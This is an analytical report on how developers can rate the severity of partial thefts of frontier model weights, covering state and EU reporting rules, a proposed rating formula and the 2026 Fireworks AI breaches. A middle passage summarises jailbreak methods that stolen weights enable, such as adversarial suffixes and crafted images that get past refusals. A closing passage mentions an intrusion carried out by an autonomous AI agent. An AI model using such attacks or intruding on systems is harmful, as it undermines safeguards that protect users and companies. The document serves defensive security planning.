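California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorized access to, or exfiltration of, the weights of a frontier model "that results in death or bodily injury", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), will use the same definition when it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

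| Rule | Weight theft a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | One that results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that it happened |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days after the developer learns that its model is involved |

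Both state laws define a model weight as a single number that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. Under a literal reading, stealing one shard is a theft of model weights, because the shard contains billions of such numbers. A master copy of the weights inside an optimizer file probably counts too. The optimizer's running averages don't count, because they play no part in turning inputs into outputs. The tokenizer and the configuration don't count either. But a lawyer could also argue that "the model weights of a frontier model" means all of the model's weights.

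The injury condition matters more than that ambiguity. If a thief copies every weight and nobody has been injured, the theft is not a critical safety incident under this part of either law. Both states give a developer 24 hours to disclose a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this emergency rule doesn't apply to a theft of weights until the theft has already injured someone.

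Both laws also cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If Anthropic counts operations the way the laws do, someone could steal one of those models whole and injure people with it without triggering this duty to report. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

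New York's original act was broader. It covered theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate's text. A developer that had lost seven of eight shards would have had to judge whether the thief could repair the copy. The governor signed that act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed in 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended version keeps the shorter deadline but uses a test based on injuries that have happened instead of risk.

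In both states a developer can correct its first report later. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also exempts these reports from the state's public records law, as California does, so a developer can give officials details it wouldn't want a thief to read.

The EU's rule applies whether or not anyone is injured. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as exfiltration of weights, and to update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The Code is voluntary, and its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*. But it covers smaller models than the state laws do, because the EU's AI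 Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and that threshold is a tenth of the American one.

The Code doesn't specify how much of a model must be stolen for a breach to count as serious. Its security measures, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says include protecting unreleased model parameters, don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The formula for a copy's worth uses a similar comparison. A signatory could reasonably use this comparison to decide whether the loss of a fragment was serious, though the Code doesn't instruct signatories to do so.

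### Company frameworks and general guidance

Both state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A company could include a rule for rating partial thefts in its framework. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base the protection a model requires on its capabilities, but none appears to include such a rule.

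Some defences against theft make partial thefts more likely. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because a model's weights are large, these limits make copying them slow, which gives the company more time to notice. If the defence works, the company stops the copy partway and then has to judge what the thief already has.

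General guidance on security incidents helps with procedure. NIST, the US standards agency, published the third revision of its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. The guide recommends that organizations prioritize incidents, estimate their magnitude and check the estimate, preserve evidence, and notify the people affected. It has no scale for rating a partial theft. It also explains that the details of incident response now change too quickly for a single fixed document to cover.

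The 2012 edition had such a scale, but it was too coarse to rate partial thefts. It labelled the theft of company secrets a "proprietary breach" and put incidents that nobody can undo, such as the publication of sensitive data, in the category "not recoverable". The theft of ten layers and the theft of a complete model would have received the same two labels.

### Harm that needs no working model

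A fragment can do damage even if no one repairs it. Two commonly cited harms are the exposure of training data that the model has memorized and easier attacks on the version that the developer still runs. Most of the evidence for each comes from complete models, so it is weaker when applied to fragments.

Large models can memorize a lot. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could memorize up to 31.5 GB. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had almost entirely memorized a few books, including the first Harry Potter novel, but hadn't memorized most of the books tested.

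The researchers had to run the model to extract that text, so their method won't work for a thief whose copy produces only garbage. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) recovered training images by calculating them from the weights, but it used complete, tiny networks trained on only a few hundred images. Nobody appears to have done the same with a fragment of a large language model.

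A badly damaged copy that still runs is a greater concern. A model can lose most of its mathematical ability and keep much of its factual knowledge, so it might also keep some of the text it memorized. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that removing weights reduces memorization, which suggests that a partial copy would reveal less of that text. However, the researchers chose which weights to remove, so the result may not hold for a partial theft. A developer can check by removing the parts the thief lacks from its own copy and prompting it with the beginnings of sensitive documents.

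Adapters need particular care in severity ratings because companies often train them on confidential records. The 207 MB adapter described earlier contains about 104 million weights. Assuming adapters memorize at the same rate as whole models, this one could hold up to 47 MB of data, or more than 10,000 pages of plain text. To run the adapter, the thief only has to download the public model.

The best-known evidence on attacks against the live model comes from Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, with success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only about 2% against Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the strings worked well on GPT because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A damaged copy of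 the target is probably much closer to the target than that open model was to GPT, so a thief's strings might work even more often, although developers now also screen prompts and answers with separate systems.

That search needs a model that runs, even if it runs poorly. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed even less, only the separate component that some models use to turn images into vectors. The researchers made harmless-looking images whose vectors matched those of harmful content, and these images got past the refusals of two complete models. Anyone who steals only the image component of a closed model could try the same attack.

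The embedding table alone gives an attacker a little help. *Fishing for Magikarp* finds likely badly trained tokens by looking for unusual rows in the embedding or output matrix. Such tokens can make a model behave strangely, but this is a minor problem compared with a thief having a working copy of the model.

An assessor also has to count whatever else was in the stolen files. As earlier sections explained, a thief can profit from design secrets or extortion without a working model. Passwords are also useful without one. For example, a folder of training settings may contain the keys to a storage account that holds the rest of the weights.

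### A proposed rating method

The method below is a new proposal that nobody has tested on a real incident. It starts with the rating the developer would give to the theft of the complete model, followed by five questions about the stolen part.

1. What function is missing?
2. Can the thief get the missing piece elsewhere?
3. How does the cost of repair compare with the thief's best alternative?
4. What harm could the files do without a working model?
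5. How sure are the responders of the other answers?

Investigators should answer the first question by naming a part of the model and what it does, such as "the attention part of every layer", instead of counting files or bytes, because the part and its function determine which evidence applies. For the second question, they should look at the public models the developer started from, the other machines the intruder reached, earlier leaks, and the access the developer sells.

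The third and fifth questions work best together. As before, let $A$ be the cost of the thief's cheapest other route to the capability, and $R$ the cost of repair. Let $p$ be the probability that the missing piece isn't really missing, because the thief already has it or can easily get it. If $R$ is no greater than $A$, the expected worth of the copy, as a share of a complete one, is

$$p + (1-p)\left(1 - \frac{R}{A}\right) = 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{R}{A}$$

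If repair costs more than the alternative, or can't be done, $R/A$ counts as 1.

The formula shows when it is worth waiting for more evidence. Suppose repair would cost 5% of the alternative. The copy is worth 95% of a complete one if the missing piece is safe and 100% if it isn't, so spending a week finding out which is true would hardly change the rating. If repair is impossible, the share is $p$, and the rating depends entirely on what the investigators find.

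A share of at least half is rated "full", and the developer responds as if the whole model had been stolen. A share of 10% to 50% is rated "reduced", and anything lower is rated "low". These cut-offs are arbitrary, but finer ones would be pointless because estimates of repair cost vary more than tenfold. The developer rates harm from the fourth question separately and uses the higher of the two ratings.

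The one exception is a theft by a group that has too little money to get the capability any other way. If that group could afford to repair the checkpoint and could finish while the capability was still scarce, the theft should get the full severity rating, no matter what share was stolen.

If a theft gets a full rating, the developer should warn the government and prepare for misuse of the model. For a reduced rating, it should look for customers whose queries could be helping a thief repair the copy, and restrict their access. For a low rating, it should close the security gap, change any exposed passwords, and record exactly what was taken.

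### Five cases

The first four cases use the 80-layer model that cost $50 million to train and has no cheaper substitute. The last case involves a company that adapted a public model of the same size.

| What the thief has | Repair cost as a share of the alternative | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of eight shards, sliced through every layer | 0.3% to 5% | Full |
| All 80 layers and the output matrix, but no embedding table | Probably under 30% | Full, with low confidence |
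| Optimizer files only | Nearly 0 with a master copy, 100% without | Full until someone checks |
| A base model from halfway through pretraining | 20% to 76% | Reduced |
| A complete adapter for a public model | Nearly 0 | Full, unless it is cheap to recreate |

**If a thief takes seven of eight shards, each containing a slice of every layer,** the copy lacks an eighth of each layer's attention heads and feed-forward units. It probably runs in some form and might take $150,000 to $2.5 million to repair, which a well-funded criminal group could pay. No one has measured the effect of an arbitrary gap like this, but the rating would change only if the repair cost at least $25 million, ten times the top of that range. The developer can measure the damage before any repair by setting the same slice to zero in its own copy. An encrypted shard doesn't count toward the seven unless the thief also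 has its key.

A copy missing only its embedding table can't process text, so a responder who tested it might record the theft as harmless. But the table has only about 1.05 billion weights, 1.5% of the total, and all the layers are intact. Repair should take less than the 2% to 30% suggested for a missing end shard, which also lacks ten layers. The table is only 2.1 GB, so an intruder could have sent it out separately without anyone noticing. If the model uses one matrix for both input and output, the thief already has the table. Confidence is low because nobody has published an attempt at this repair, and a developer that wanted a better estimate would have to try it.

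A thief who takes only the optimizer files still gets the whole model under the most common set-up, because those files include a master copy of the weights. Without a master copy, the thief can't repair the model, so the expected share is the probability that the files contain one. The developer can check its own copy of the files within hours, so it should provisionally rate the theft as full and correct the rating the same day if necessary.

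**A base model from the middle of pretraining** gets a reduced rating, because three of four estimates make it worth less than half of a finished model. If the developer divides its spending as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, finishing every remaining stage would cost the thief about 60% of the total. Skipping the rest of pretraining and going straight to the final phase would cut that to 20% but produce a slightly weaker model. If reinforcement learning makes up half of all spending, the figures are 76% and 53%. The rating should rise to full if the developer does little reinforcement learning. The copy also hasn't been trained to refuse requests, which matters if the thief publishes it.

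**A small adapter** gives the thief a complete model, because the rest of the model is public. The rating therefore depends on how hard the adapter's training would be to repeat. If repeating it would be expensive or impossible, the theft is as severe as losing the company's complete model. If anyone could recreate the adapter for a few dollars, the rating is low. If the public model took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the theft almost certainly falls outside both state laws, however valuable the adapter is.

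### When a later theft completes an earlier one

A developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, so a fragment that is nearly worthless today may become valuable if the same thief, or someone who bought or downloaded the fragment, gets another piece.

Two thefts that look alike can differ greatly in severity. Suppose half of the shards are worth $5 million to a thief and all eight are worth $50 million. The first theft takes shards 1 to 4 and the second takes shards 5 to 8. Rated separately, each is worth $5 million. But the second one adds $45 million, because it completes the model. In general, if $W(S)$ is the worth of a set of pieces $S$, a developer that has already lost $S$ and now loses $T$ should rate the new theft by

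$$W(S \cup T) - W(S)$$

and not by $W(T)$. This requires a record, kept for each model, of every piece that has ever left. A rating of low should never mean deleting the incident from that record.

A thief can combine shards from different thefts only if they fit together. Shards from checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart probably fit, but shards from separate training runs don't. An earlier fragment therefore stays useful for longer if the developer keeps building new products on the same base model. The developer can prevent old and new shards from fitting together by training a new base model. Rearranging the weights after the first theft also makes them harder to combine, although a skilled thief may be able to reverse that.

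A theft can also become less damaging to the developer over time. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the capability can be recorded as no longer scarce, but memorized customer data in the same files stays sensitive.

### Whether to assume the worst

The simplest policy is to treat every partial theft as a full one until someone shows otherwise. The evidence on repair supports this for most gaps. Missing layers, slices and matrices all seem to take little compute to replace compared with training a new model, and a thief who starts repairs immediately benefits from every week the developer spends deciding how to rate the theft. Responders also tend to discover more losses as an investigation continues.

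Notion, a maker of office software, benefited from such caution in November 2026. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), its supplier Fireworks AI told it on the evening of November 2 that intruders had reached a small dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and it deleted all its data there a day later. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and the final dataset included customers' chats with Notion's AI. The quick response couldn't recover those chats, but it cut off any further loss three days before Notion learned that customer data might be involved.

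The first argument against the policy is the harm it can do. Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and Notion switched off a product feature. A company that announces the loss of its best model may also lose customers and invite extortion, and if the files turn out to hold only running averages, people will take its next warning less seriously. Engineers may become slower to report odd transfers if every one is treated as an emergency.

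How much a fast response can still prevent decides much of this argument. Let $b$ be the loss that a full response would prevent if the theft is equivalent to a full one, $c$ the cost of a false alarm, and $q$ the probability that the theft is equivalent to a full one. A full response pays for itself when

$$q > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Suppose a false alarm costs $2 million and a full response to a real theft could prevent a loss of $50 million. The developer should then respond fully if the probability that the alarm is justified is above 4%. But because the stolen weights are already gone, the response may prevent only a twentieth of that loss, or $2.5 million, which would raise the threshold to 44%. The case for responding fully at low probabilities is therefore strongest when something can still be protected, such as other shards on a machine the intruder can reach, or software that others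 could patch before the thief uses the model to attack it.

A developer should assume the worst internally and be more careful in public. For any file that might contain weights, it should immediately cut off access, preserve logs and check which files do contain weights, since these steps take little effort and are easy to reverse. It should wait for facts before making a public statement, and the statement should include what is still unknown. It shouldn't publicly identify the missing layers, because that would tell other thieves what to look for, but it can give regulators that detail in a confidential report. The developer should lower the rating only on positive evidence, such as proof that the shards were encrypted and the key is safe, and not because nobody has found signs of a larger theft.

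### What the Fireworks notices settled

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 business customers. Its breaches in October 2026 are a rare public case of a company saying that intruders reached incomplete models. On October 6, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company's first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9, the company said in an updated bulletin that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

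Reports of the second bulletin describe the loss in noticeably different ways:

| Source | What it says the intruders reached |
|---|---|
| Fireworks' post, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes it | "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" |
| David | Incomplete model weights |
| Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* | "datasets and other AI-related data" |
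| Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* | Model weights |
| 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* | Parts of datasets and unfinished model weights |

Greig's report omits that the loss included weights, and Seyfferth's summary omits that they were incomplete. The company's phrase, "incomplete model", is more precise than either but has two meanings. It may refer to a finished model with files missing, or to a full set of files from a training run that hadn't ended, which is how 杨 understood it. A finished model missing one shard in eight would rate as full, while a copy from halfway through a run would rate as reduced.

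It is also unclear which break-in exposed the models. On October 24, 18 days after the first break-in was discovered, an intruder used a breach at a cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal and David link the incomplete models to the earlier break-in, while Greig mentions the "AI-related data" only after describing the later one. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the later break-in included tens of thousands of files. None of these accounts says whether it exposed parts of a model that the earlier one had missed, or whether the same people carried out both.

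The word "incomplete" is less reassuring here because Fireworks customers use the service to run and fine-tune open-weight models. A stolen model may well be a modified public one, and a thief could fill any gaps from the original. The exposed weights could even be adapters. However, Fireworks links the activity to a group that steals and resells access to AI models, which suggests that the thieves were looking for credentials. They may have no interest in repairing the weights themselves, but could still sell them to someone who would.

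The known damage came from data and keys. An attacker used the credentials of Fireworks, Uber's AI supplier, to read driver's licence details, and state filings so far list nearly 7,900 people affected (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*). The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records from its coding agents. Passwords in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. All three companies point to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused their incidents.

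The two incidents are documented in different detail partly because of the law. Uber had to notify state attorneys general about the licences, and those filings give dates and numbers of people. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required a similar account of the incomplete models, since nobody reported an injury and Fireworks' customers are unlikely to have trained models above the $10^{26}$-operation threshold on its platform.

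Other first notices also leave open how much was taken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published in July within days of an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials while the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. That is reasonable so early on, but Fireworks had been investigating for a month by November 9. Without helping a thief, it could have said whether the models were unfinished or had files missing, and whether they were versions of public models. Its affected customers need both answers to rate their own losses.
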